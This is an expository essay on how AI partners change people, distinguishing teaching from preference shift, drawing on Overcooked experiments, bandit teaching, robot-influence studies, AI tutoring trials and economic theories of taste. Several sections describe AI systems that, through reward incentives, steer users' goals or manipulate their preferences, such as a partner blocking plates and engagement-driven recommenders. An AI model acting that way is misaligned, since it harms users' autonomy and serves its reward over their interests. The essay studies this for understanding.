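# Teaching a partner skills versus shifting their preferences and goals

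## Two kinds of influence an AI partner can have on a person

An AI system that repeatedly works with the same person changes that person. It can make them more skilled or better informed, and it can also change what they want. Both effects concern researchers in human-robot interaction, recommender systems and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. The two effects can look alike to an observer, and a system may score equally well by producing either one.

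Overcooked, a cooking game that is a popular test of human-AI teamwork, shows the difficulty. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Under the rules in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), they put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a delivery zone. Both cooks earn the same reward for each delivery.

Suppose a person plays this game with an AI partner. The person enjoys serving, finds handling onions boring, and loses time by waiting until the soup is ready to fetch a plate. In one version, the partner sets a plate beside the pot while the soup is still cooking. The person uses it to serve the soup as soon as it is ready, and after a few rounds starts fetching the plate early without help. Deliveries go up as a result. In the other version, the partner blocks the plates whenever the person heads for them. This leaves the person only onions to handle,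 and after enough rounds the person comes to like the work and chooses it even when the way to the plates is clear. Deliveries also go up in this version, because the partner serves faster than the person.

Both versions are invented, but the moves in them come from a real study. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of people playing with other people. One agent moved a plate to the counter near its human partner, who then dropped an onion and plated the soup. In a task where tomato soup was worth double, another agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes. Hong and colleagues describe this switch as a change in the partner's strategy. The partner's liking for onions was added for the story, and it is what makes the second version troubling.

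### What can change in the person

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a soup needs three onions. A skill is something a person can reliably do, such as reaching the pot with a plate just as the soup finishes. Competence is what a person can do unaided, and it includes the accuracy of the beliefs they act on. A player who serves quickly only when the partner has laid out the plate has therefore not become more competent.

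A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes or activities. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player in a kitchen who dislikes onions and so picks up only tomatoes. A final preference is for something wanted for its own sake. An instrumental preference is for something wanted as a means to something else, so it changes when the person's beliefs about the means change. For example, two players might both load onions all day, one because she thinks her partner serves faster and the other because he likes onions. The first would go back to the plates if she had a slow partner, but learning about his partner's speed would not change the second player's preference. Someone watching a single round would see the same behaviour from both.

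A goal is an outcome that a person is pursuing, whether as a means or for its own sake. Goals can change while final preferences stay the same. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who steers a robot arm toward one target, then switches to another on realizing that it is easier to reach. The person's goal changes because they understand the arm better.

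*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences more finely, into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. These layers can conflict in one person at the same moment. A player may want to rest while also aiming for a high score and thinking of herself as someone who does her share. The question of what she wants can therefore have several answers, and an influence may strengthen one layer while weakening another.

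Teaching is influence that raises competence, judged by a standard that does not depend on what the teacher wants. In the kitchen, time is such a standard, because fetching the plate early saves time no matter who recommends it. Tian and colleagues use the word in much the same way, for robot actions chosen to quickly correct a person's understanding. Preference shift is a change in what a person wants, compared with what they would have wanted without the influence. The definition needs this baseline because people also change for other reasons. The player might have tired of serving after fifty rounds with any partner, in which case the partner did not cause the change.

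"Teaching" and "preference shift" describe what changed in a person, and whether the change was acceptable needs a separate argument. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions shape preferences on purpose, often with wide approval, as when moral education cultivates fairness or public health programmes discourage smoking. Teaching can also make a person very good at something that harms them.

### How the AI partner chooses its actions

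The partner acts by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of taking each available action in each situation. Designers usually write a reward function, which scores outcomes, and let the system find a policy that scores well, rather than writing the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, the system does this by trying actions and learning to favour those that lead to more reward over time. Hong and colleagues trained their agents with a variant that learns from stored records of past play instead of new trials with people.

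A reward function defines success but leaves open how to achieve it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the formal framework, warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them while losing the game, so the designer should reward only the win. The kitchen's reward, given for each delivered soup, is of this recommended type. It still does not distinguish the two versions of the story, because soups are delivered in both and the score does not depend on how the person came to play their part.

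Economists and AI researchers also use reward functions to describe what a person values, a second use that is easy to confuse with the first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses them this way and lets the person's reward function change over time, partly under the influence of the AI system. The same event, such as an hour spent on onions, can then score low by the person's earlier values and high by their later ones. A designer who wants to satisfy the person has to decide which score to use.

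How far ahead a system looks also matters. The usual formula adds up future rewards and gives less weight to later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, every term after the first is zero, so the system counts only the immediate reward and is called myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as near ones. A designer can also cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps. Either way, the optimization horizon is the number of future steps the system counts when it chooses an action. Standing in front of the plates reduces deliveries now and increases reward only later, after the person has changed, so a myopic partner has no reason to do it. But teaching also often takes time from making soup now in order to make more later, so a long horizon does not by itself identify objectionable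 influence.

Outside the kitchen, this worry comes up most often with recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees next. Many of them aim for engagement, measured by clicks or viewing time, for example. Carroll and colleagues note that when designers train a recommender by reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is generally the engagement at that step. Because engagement is a measure of the person's own reactions, their tastes affect the reward almost directly. In the kitchen, the score is the number of soups, so tastes affect it only through the work the person does.

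### Why a partner cannot avoid influence

People learn from what they observe, including a partner's actions. Tian and colleagues begin with someone who has never controlled a robot arm and assumes that it will stop and start instantly. The person pushes forward, sees the arm lag behind, and revises the assumption. Their account treats human learning as a dynamical system in which each observation changes the person's picture of the world, and the robot affects those observations whether or not anyone intends it to.

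The same argument applies to preferences, because people often find out what they like by trying things. A player who never handles the plates has no chance to discover that they like serving. If the partner always leaves the onions to the player, the player gets a lot of experience with that task and may come to like or hate it. Kanwal and Tran add that even asking people what they want can affect the answer, since the wording of a question changes which option people favour. A partner that checks the player's preferences before every round can therefore still influence them.

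An AI partner's influence builds up with repetition. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) studies a robot that passes blocks to a person, who stacks them into a tower. The person decides what to build next based partly on how the robot passed the blocks last time. Each round therefore affects the next, and a habit that starts as a reaction to the robot can become the person's usual way of building. A designer might reasonably treat the person as fixed in a single encounter, but that assumption fails over hundreds of encounters. A designer can then choose which influence the partner has, but can't eliminate its influence, because even a partner that stands still teaches the person that they must do all the work.

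### Deliberate influence and side effects of training

Designers sometimes want an AI partner to influence a person. Parekh and colleagues train the block-passing robot to maximize its reward over repeated rounds. Its target is a particular tower, so it learns which block to push closer to get the person to build that tower. Tian and colleagues also want influence, but so that the person can operate the arm well alone. Both teams could say beforehand what change they wanted in the person.

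In other cases, training produces influence that nobody asked for. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains this in terms of incentives. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Suppose that designers want a video service to hold viewers' interest, and reward it for viewing time. Steering people into a very long series could then raise its reward, because viewers who have already spent hours on the series feel bound to finish. The system could learn this tactic without any designer thinking of it. A similar problem arises with chatbots. Developers commonly train them on human judgements of their answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this method may reward a model for manipulating its users.

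An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may have too little data or capacity to find it. Carroll and colleagues therefore distinguish incentive from intent. They ascribe intent to a system when its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective. They use this definition to distinguish systematic influence from accidental influence, without making any claim about machine minds, and they hold designers responsible in either case.

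An AI partner can also change how people divide the work when neither its designers nor its reward aimed at that. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) paired people in the onion kitchen with an agent that had trained only with copies of itself and was no longer learning. Over twenty rounds, the people took on a growing share of the deliveries and seemed less inclined to load the pot, while the team's score stayed roughly level. An agent trained this way could not have learned to push people toward serving. However, the study was a demonstration of research software with 23 players in the analysis, and the players might have changed in the same way with a human partner.

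*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a work on robots that adapt to their users, similarly divides manipulation into intentional and unintentional kinds. It places the intentional kind mainly in the design phase, when developers build goals such as engagement or compliance into the system, and describes the unintentional kind as a by-product of long personalised interaction. Reading the designers' plans can expose only the intentional kind, so someone has to look at what happens to the users to find the unintentional kind.

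Both teaching and preference shift can be intended or unintended. A tutor teaches on purpose, but a player may also learn a faster route by watching a partner that was not built to instruct. An advertiser tries to make people want something, and an AI trained on a badly chosen reward may do the same without anyone intending it. Hong and colleagues call influence a double-edged sword because an agent that knows more than the person can coach them, but the same agent with the wrong objective can make them worse off.

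### Three questions

Three questions remain. One is how teaching differs from preference shift, and whether an observer who sees only behaviour can tell them apart. The definitions are fairly clear in theory, but new beliefs also create new instrumental preferences. For example, a player who has learned a better route will also want different things from minute to minute.

Another question is which tests distinguish an acceptable change from an objectionable one. The behaviour alone may not be enough to tell. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that nudges a person to stand up. If the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge may serve that person; if an insurer wants to enforce its rules on behaviour, the same nudge may be exploitation. Two candidate tests focus on the person instead. The first is reversibility, or whether the change fades when the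 influence stops or the person can undo it. The second is later endorsement, or whether the person, once changed, approves of the change or of how it came about. The onion player might enthusiastically approve, which could mean either that the partner's influence was acceptable or that the test is flawed.

Optimization may favour one kind of influence over the other. A system that can raise its reward either by making people more capable or by making them want what is easy to supply will tend toward whichever yields more reward, which depends on its reward function and time horizon. If changing what people want is regularly the easier way to raise reward, the designers' good intentions offer little protection against it.

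## How teaching improves a partner's competence

Teaching succeeds when a person's beliefs become more accurate, or when they perform better without help on something they already cared about. In a cooking game, an observer could test the first by comparing when a player expects the soup to be ready with the actual cooking time, and the second by timing how quickly she serves it in a round where nobody sets out the plate for her.

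The word "already" matters in this definition because a player can improve at a task she never wanted to do. If her partner keeps her handling onions, she will probably get quicker at it. But if she never wanted to handle them, her new speed is weak evidence of teaching, because her partner chose the task as well as the training.

Teaching takes time away from making soup, so a partner built to maximize deliveries will teach only if the player's improvement makes up for the lost time.

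### When teaching pays

In *To Teach or not to Teach?*, Stone and Kraus (2010) studied this trade-off with a story about two robots that collect cans. The older robot, which cannot be reprogrammed, works on two beaches and always returns to the one with the higher average haul so far. The newer robot has reliable forecasts for every beach and can also reach a third, richer one. The robots cannot talk, but each sees where the other went and how many cans it brought back, and the older robot includes the newer one's hauls in its averages. The newer robot can therefore teach by working on a poorer beach where its haul will give the older robot useful information.

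Mathematically, this is a bandit problem, in which each of several "arms", like those on slot machines, gives a random reward around a fixed average. Suppose the teacher's own arm averages 10 and the learner's two arms average 9 and 5. The learner has tried each of its arms once and by chance got 6 from the better arm and 7 from the worse, so it favours the worse arm. If the teacher ignores this and pulls its own arm, the pair can expect a total of 10 + 5 = 15 in the next round.

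If the teacher instead pulls the learner's better arm, it gives up 10 − 9 = 1. A payoff above 8 would raise the learner's average for that arm above 7, and the learner would switch. It would then expect 9 per turn instead of 5, a gain of 4. Let q be the probability that one teaching pull causes the switch, and n the number of turns the learner has left. Assume for now that the learner would otherwise stay with the worse arm, and that once it switches it does not go back. Teaching pays when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

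4 × q × n > 1

With one turn left, teaching is worthwhile if the chance that the learner switches arms is above one in four. In Stone and Kraus's version of the example, the chance is above one half, so the pair's expected total payoff with teaching is more than 16. If the chance were only one in twenty, the learner would need at least six remaining turns for the teaching pull to be worthwhile.

Assuming that the learner would otherwise never switch overstates the benefit of teaching, because the learner also learns from its own pulls. One typical payoff of 5 from the worse arm would bring that arm's average down from 7 to 6, level with the better arm. The teacher should therefore count only the turns on which its demonstration changes the learner's choice, which may be few even in a long game.

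Teaching that is worthwhile in a short game can be a mistake in a longer one. Stone and Kraus give a case in which each arm yields either 1 or 0 and the learner has seen tens of thousands of pulls, so that its averages for the two arms are almost equal. Teaching gains slightly more than it gives up when one round is left, but not when two are left. With two left, the learner is about to pull the worse arm, will most likely get 0, and will then switch to the better arm on its own. A teaching pull will most likely get 0 too, which lowers the better arm's average and delays the switch. An honest demonstration can therefore leave the learner worse informed if the result is unlucky.

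Stone and Kraus also proved that the teacher should never pull the worst arm, even to put the learner off it. The teacher also should not teach when the learner already favours the better of its two arms. The learner's estimates may still be far off, but correcting them would not improve its next choice, so an agent that teaches to raise the team's score will leave those errors alone. In one 15-round example, their algorithm worked out the best move in 81,600 possible situations, and teaching was best in only 1,300 of them.

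A successful demonstration clearly counts as teaching. The learner's estimate moves toward the arm's true average, and the learner then chooses well without further help while the teacher returns to its own arm. The learner's goal is still a high payoff, and only its ranking of the arms, which was always a means to that goal, has changed.

### Planning around what a person believes

The teacher in the bandit problem has an exact description of how the learner learns. No such description exists for a person, so Tian and colleagues estimate one from behaviour. Their method has four steps.

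The method first represents the person's internal model, meaning what they currently believe about the task, as a list of numbers called θ (theta). For someone steering a robot arm by hand gestures, θ might describe how strongly they expect the arm to respond to a command and how far they expect it to drift to one side. The robot tracks θ as part of the state, alongside the arm's position.

Next they link belief to action. They assume that people usually choose actions that would work well if their beliefs were true, with some random error:

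P(u | x; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u; θ))

Here u is the person's action, x is the physical situation, and Q is the total reward the person would expect after that action if θ were correct. The formula assigns higher probability to actions with a higher Q. A person who repeatedly stops short of the target therefore gives evidence about how responsive they think the arm is.

The third step is to estimate the learning rule, which gives the person's next θ from their starting beliefs and everything they have seen and done since. Because nobody can record θ directly, Tian and colleagues record people getting used to a new robot and fit a neural network to maximize the probability of the actions those people took. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the arm's physics with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic function.

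Finally, the robot plans its own actions with this learning rule built into its predictions. The arm carries out an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's, and the person learns from the movement that results. For teaching, the robot's reward at each moment is:

r = −‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

The first term penalizes the distance between the person's beliefs, θ, and the arm's true physics, θ*. The second penalizes the robot for overriding the person, where u is the blended command and u_H is the person's own. The best plan is usually to intervene early and then withdraw. With simulated learners, the robot stopped intervening in every setting but one. In that setting, the learner ignored small errors, so its beliefs never became quite accurate and the robot kept intervening.

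Tian and colleagues then tried the method on people. Twelve volunteers practised without assistance to supply data for the learning rule, and ten others were tested. Each of the ten moved a real robot arm to four targets in a diamond pattern, guiding it with an index finger in front of a webcam. Software made the arm drift in one of two directions. Each person made three attempts of about a minute with a teaching robot and three without one. The drift differed between the two conditions, and the order of the conditions varied. The researchers measured how far each person's commands were from the best possible commands for that arm.

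Participants gave commands significantly closer to the best ones with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first, which took the arm further off course but made the drift easier to notice. As with the teacher's pull in the bandit, a worse result at the start led to better ones later. However, participants did not report finding the arm easier to control or understanding it better.

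This is promising but incomplete evidence of teaching. The participants were a small group of young adults with technical backgrounds. The robot also supplied half of each command throughout the teaching condition. The measure covered only the person's half, but the robot's half helped determine where the arm was when the person had to act, which could have made good commands easier to find. Nobody tested whether the participants could steer the drifting arm better on their own after the teaching ended.

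### The same method can change a person's goal

Tian and colleagues let θ describe physics, the person's goal, or reward weights, which represent how much the person cares about different aspects of the task. The learning rule and the planner work the same way in each case, although a robot that sees only movements may struggle to tell which of these has changed.

Two scenarios with simulated people tested both alternatives. In one, a person guides the robot arm to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. In the other, the person wants to move the arm straight to a cup, but the robot has information that a grasp from above is more likely to succeed. The robot's reward in both scenarios depends only on how well the task goes, by the robot's own standard, and how little the robot has to intervene, not on the person's beliefs or wishes.

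The robot changed the simulated people's goals and preferences anyway. It pushed hard at first, until the person wanted what it was steering toward, and then needed little effort. A comparison robot that treated people as unchanging did not push hard enough to persuade anyone. It worked against the person for a while, then let their commands through.

Tian and colleagues assume that the robot knows best, and in these scenarios it does. A real person who realized that two trays were full would change their goal because their beliefs had become more accurate, and that would be teaching. The simulated people instead update their goals and preferences from the arm's movements, so they come to want the tray that the arm keeps heading for. Whether the other trays are full doesn't affect the update, so a robot steering toward a full tray could change their minds in the same way.

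When θ represents physics, the arm's properties determine θ*, so a designer who enters the wrong value has made a measurable mistake. If θ represents a goal instead, the designer chooses θ*. The robot still earns reward for aligning the person with θ*, but its success no longer means that the person has become more accurate or capable.

The block-passing robot of Parekh and colleagues has no such standard. In their user study, it got people to build its chosen tower in fewer than 35 rounds. Their method does not measure how well a person understands the task, so we cannot tell from this result whether anyone became a better builder.

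### Testing people without the help

A partner can also improve a person's results without making her more competent, for example by laying out every plate in a cooking game. If the player stops watching the pot because a plate always appears, she may get worse at serving alone. Testing what she can do without the help distinguishes teaching from help.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand mathematics pupils at a high school in Turkey. The study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, and a preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat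 an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The conditions differed only in the practice period. Some classes had just their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to act as a tutor. A third group had GPT Tutor, the same model given the correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes, and told to offer hints without giving away the answer.

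On a scale from 0 to 1, pupils without AI averaged 0.28 in practice. GPT Base raised this by 0.14 (48%) and GPT Tutor by 0.36 (127%). In the exam, pupils without AI averaged 0.32, and those who had practised with GPT Base scored 0.05 (17%) lower. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those without AI. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm but did not measurably improve what pupils could do alone.

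Bastani and colleagues concluded that the drop occurred mainly because pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" GPT Base could also have taught pupils wrong methods, since it answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. To check this, the researchers compared problems on which it erred often with problems on which it erred rarely. Its faulty reasoning hurt practice scores badly but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems.

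The pupils with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The people steering the robot arm, by contrast, improved without feeling that they had. A person's own sense of having learned is therefore a poor substitute for an unaided test.

Adults learning a new tool for work can also learn less when an AI can do the task for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that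 difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. From screen recordings, they also sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked with it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
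|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, or better. However, these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the library. Everyone also had instructions to work as fast as they could, which gave them a reason to let the assistant do the work. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would have remembered later.

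Other trials have found that AI help can teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people received algebra or statistics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though learning did not differ significantly between the two groups that received hints.

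A newer trial found a benefit even when students used AI while writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in supervised sessions, with or without AI, then tested them immediately and again a week later. In the March 2026 draft, access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. This is stronger evidence of competence than a gain measured only minutes after the work.

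These results may be compatible with the losses among the pupils and programmers. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time on writing and more on finding information. The AI took over work that the test did not measure, which left more time for learning the topic. GPT Base, by contrast, could do the work that the pupils' exam would require. If this explanation is right, the effect of help on competence depends on which part of the work the person stops doing. The trials also differ in age group, subject and software, so the explanation needs a direct test.

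Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast current AI systems with a human mentor, who puts a person's growth ahead of immediate results. A mentor may therefore hold back an answer, much as the bandit's teacher gives up a better payoff. Training gives an AI system no reason to give up immediate results unless it rewards the person's later improvement as well as the quality of the assisted work.

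Without an experiment, a company may not be able to tell whether its system is teaching. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is much easier to see people applying skills than acquiring them in the records companies keep of AI use. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use these systems.

Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI while only one is learning from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for signs of learning in existing records of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among users with no link to the teams of two major programming competitions, but not among users linked to those teams. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out that people who were already learning faster used AI differently.

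## How influence changes what a person wants

A partner in a cooking game can change which tasks a player wants to do by showing her something new about the game, giving her a chance to find out what she enjoys, keeping her at one task until she grows fond of it, or drawing her attention to considerations she used to ignore. These influences often act together, but they differ in whether they change a final preference or only an instrumental one.

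### New information

Suppose the player serves the soup because she thinks she is faster at it than her partner. The team makes 10 deliveries in a round if the faster cook serves and 6 if the slower one does. She puts the chance that her partner is faster at 0.2, so she expects:

Serving herself: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 deliveries

Loading onions: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 deliveries

Then she watches her partner serve a few soups, and raises her estimate of the chance to 0.9. By the same calculation, serving is now worth 6.4 deliveries and loading onions 9.6, so she switches to the onions. Her instrumental preference has changed, but her final preference hasn't, because she still values a delivery exactly as much as before.

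A partner could produce the same switch by deceiving her about its speed, and that would not be teaching.

Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice treat preferences as fixed, so only the agent's information can change. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, calls this standard picture classical conditioning: the person's information changes while her fundamental beliefs and desires stay the same. He compares it with a model in which her prior beliefs can change too, and with a more general one in which her fundamental desires can also change.

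### Finding out what one enjoys

A player who tries serving for the first time and likes it may have discovered something that was already true of her. She already wanted an enjoyable game, and now she has a more accurate belief about which task provides one. Her final preferences need not have changed, and the partner who handed her the plates has taught her something.

*Demand*, a survey chapter on the economics of the arts, mentions a similar theory called "learning by consuming", in which people discover their tastes by sampling. On this theory, a first evening at the opera gives someone evidence about whether she likes opera, and it may suggest that she doesn't.

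However, the word "discover" implies that the liking already existed. Kanwal and Tran cite the philosopher John Dewey for the view that goals emerge during action and people adjust them in response to what happens. If that is right, the first few rounds of serving partly created the player's liking for it. She may also start to want to serve for its own sake, even in rounds where she is tired and does not enjoy it much. She then has a new final preference, although a discovery led her to it.

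### Repetition

The onion player whose partner blocked the plates developed a new liking by doing the same work round after round, rather than discovering one he already had. His final preference changed, and this is the clearest of the four cases.

Some experimental evidence suggests that doing something changes how much people like it. Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people, after choosing between two options, valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later studies found this effect mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Part of the effect seems to come from people inferring what they like from what they do, as when someone concludes that she must like jazz because she keeps putting it on. A partner that steers people's choices would therefore most influence the preferences of those who don't yet know what they want.

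Repeated behaviour alone does not show that a taste has formed. Kanwal and Tran also describe the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. They may dislike what they are doing. People also repeat a choice to save effort. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) describes a shopper who keeps returning to one seller because comparing prices takes time. She would compare more often if it became easier, so her loyalty is little evidence of what she likes.

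### Attention and social pressure

A person's ranking can also change when she learns no new fact and gains no new experience. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a formal account of how. They assume that people rank options by some of their properties and ignore the rest. The properties that count for a person at a given moment make up her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. Together these determine her preferences:

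x ≽ y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Here x ≽ y means that a person likes x at least as much as y, and ≥ is the weighing relation. In the paper's example, someone chooses among cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Her weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. While she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. Once health matters to her as well, she prefers the healthy cake, though she may have known all along which cake was sweet and which was healthy.

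Information changes the probabilities a person gives to outcomes but not her ranking of fully described outcomes. A change in her motivating reasons, M, alters that ranking even when she is certain about every outcome, so it counts as a change in final preference under the definition used here. Dietrich and List also allow another reading, in which her preferences over the cakes as she perceives them are stable and only her perception changes. They think psychology may have to decide between the two readings.

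Dietrich and List give three formal reasons why treating her new attention to health as information does not work in general. One is that people can update only on possibilities to which they already gave some probability, so on this account they could never start to care about something that had not occurred to them. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues likewise argue in *Preference Change* for a model in which preferences can change when unforeseen possibilities come to light.

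Information alone also doesn't explain why a man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar. He predicts that the wine's tempting properties will stand out once he is inside and reverse his preference. If only information could change his preferences, he would have no reason to avoid the bar, since he would expect to choose at least as well with more information. Learning also tends to rule out possibilities for good, so it cannot easily explain why someone's preferences switch back and forth as her surroundings change.

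A theory would explain very little if it could account for any choice by assuming whatever motivational state fits. Dietrich and List reply that researchers can make their theory testable by stating in advance which observable situations produce which motivational states. Even a partial assumption limits the possible preferences. If at most three properties can motivate a person at once, for example, that person can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 ranks.

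Other people can change what a person takes into account when making a choice. In a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who looks only at her own points does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A player who adds in the other's points does better by cooperating, because the total is 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other player defects. A partner who keeps mentioning the other player's score could lead someone who had ignored it to start counting it, without telling her anything new.

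Social pressure can also change what a person does without changing what she ultimately wants. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which software agents selectively encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people in a network, and overall cooperation rose. The participants might have come to care more about each other, or they might have expected to benefit from cooperating. Stigler and Becker explain fashion by this second kind of motive. Distinction is scarce, so when some people gain it by wearing new clothes, others lose it and have to buy new clothes to get it back, whether or not they like them. A person who conforms for this reason would presumably stop if nobody could see her.

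### Stigler and Becker's argument that tastes are constant

Stigler and Becker go much further than explaining fashion. They propose that economists treat everyone's tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for other explanations when behaviour changes. Their main example is the common observation that the more good music people hear, the more they want. The argument runs as follows:

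1. A person's basic tastes do not change. She has a fixed utility function, which assigns a value to each combination of the things she ultimately wants.
2. What she ultimately wants is never a concert ticket or an hour of listening. She uses these, together with her time and skill, to produce something for herself, which Stigler and Becker call music appreciation.
3. A more skilled listener gets more appreciation out of each hour.
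4. Listening builds the skill, as does education.
5. Each unit of appreciation therefore costs an experienced listener less, and people take more of what becomes cheaper.

On this account, an experienced listener consumes more music appreciation because it now takes her less time and effort, while her taste for it has not changed.

The cost in the fifth premise is a "shadow price", since nobody sells appreciation in a shop:

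price of appreciation = w / MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the extra appreciation an hour produces, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now builds her skill. Suppose an hour is worth $12 to her. As a novice she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so a unit costs $12 before subtracting A. With experience she gets three units an hour, and the cost before subtracting A falls to $4. But A shrinks as fewer years remain, which raises the cost, so Stigler and Becker have to assume that her growing skill lowers it by more.

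In the model, she may spend more or less time on music, depending on how she responds to the lower price. If she takes six units a day instead of one, her listening goes from one hour to two. If she takes only two units, it falls to 40 minutes. Stigler and Becker can therefore predict how people respond to prices, which they could not do by simply claiming that tastes have changed.

They apply the same approach to heroin. The user wants euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria as it becomes harder to produce, he takes more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. His increased use then doesn't reflect a stronger taste for the drug.

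If this argument holds for the kitchen example, the partner that blocked the plates didn't change what the onion player wanted. He always wanted enjoyment, and fifty rounds of practice made him better at getting it from onions. If every preference shift worked like this, there would be no separate class of influence to worry about.

### Objections to the argument

On Stigler and Becker's account, an influence that leaves tastes constant may teach people, mislead them or reduce their capacity for enjoyment, so not every apparent change of taste is learning. They hold that advertising works by making a household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product will give it more of what it wants. An incorrect belief makes the person less competent. The heroin user in their example has not learned anything either, since his capacity for euphoria has declined.

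Another objection is that Stigler and Becker's argument only renames a change of taste. Callahan (2001) points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would ordinarily say his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could answer that he has become better at enjoying vanilla, but they would need evidence of this other than his eating it.

A later version of the theory makes the problem easier to see. *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015), a set of notes on that version, gives the utility function as:

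U(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)]

Here c is consumption of an addictive good, y is consumption of an ordinary one, and S is a stock of "addictive capital". The function u stays fixed, but as S grows, a person may start to rank the addictive good above the ordinary one. An economist can call her tastes constant because u is constant, but "preference" here means her ranking of activities, which has changed.

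Stigler and Becker say that their thesis that tastes are constant cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. But an assumption can help predict how much people will buy without accurately describing what they want. The assumption's long use is also weak evidence that it is true, since Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, finds that economists have largely ignored changes in preference.

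Greater skill is a good explanation for a new preference when there is evidence of the skill besides the preference itself. An experienced listener can follow a melody as it passes between instruments, or tell two performances apart with her eyes closed. She can do both unaided, and a teacher can test them. The onion player may load the pot faster, but the only evidence that he has become more skilled at enjoying the work is that he now likes it. Skill also cannot explain preferences that change with a person's surroundings, as the drinker's do at the bar, because people don't lose and regain a skill in one evening.

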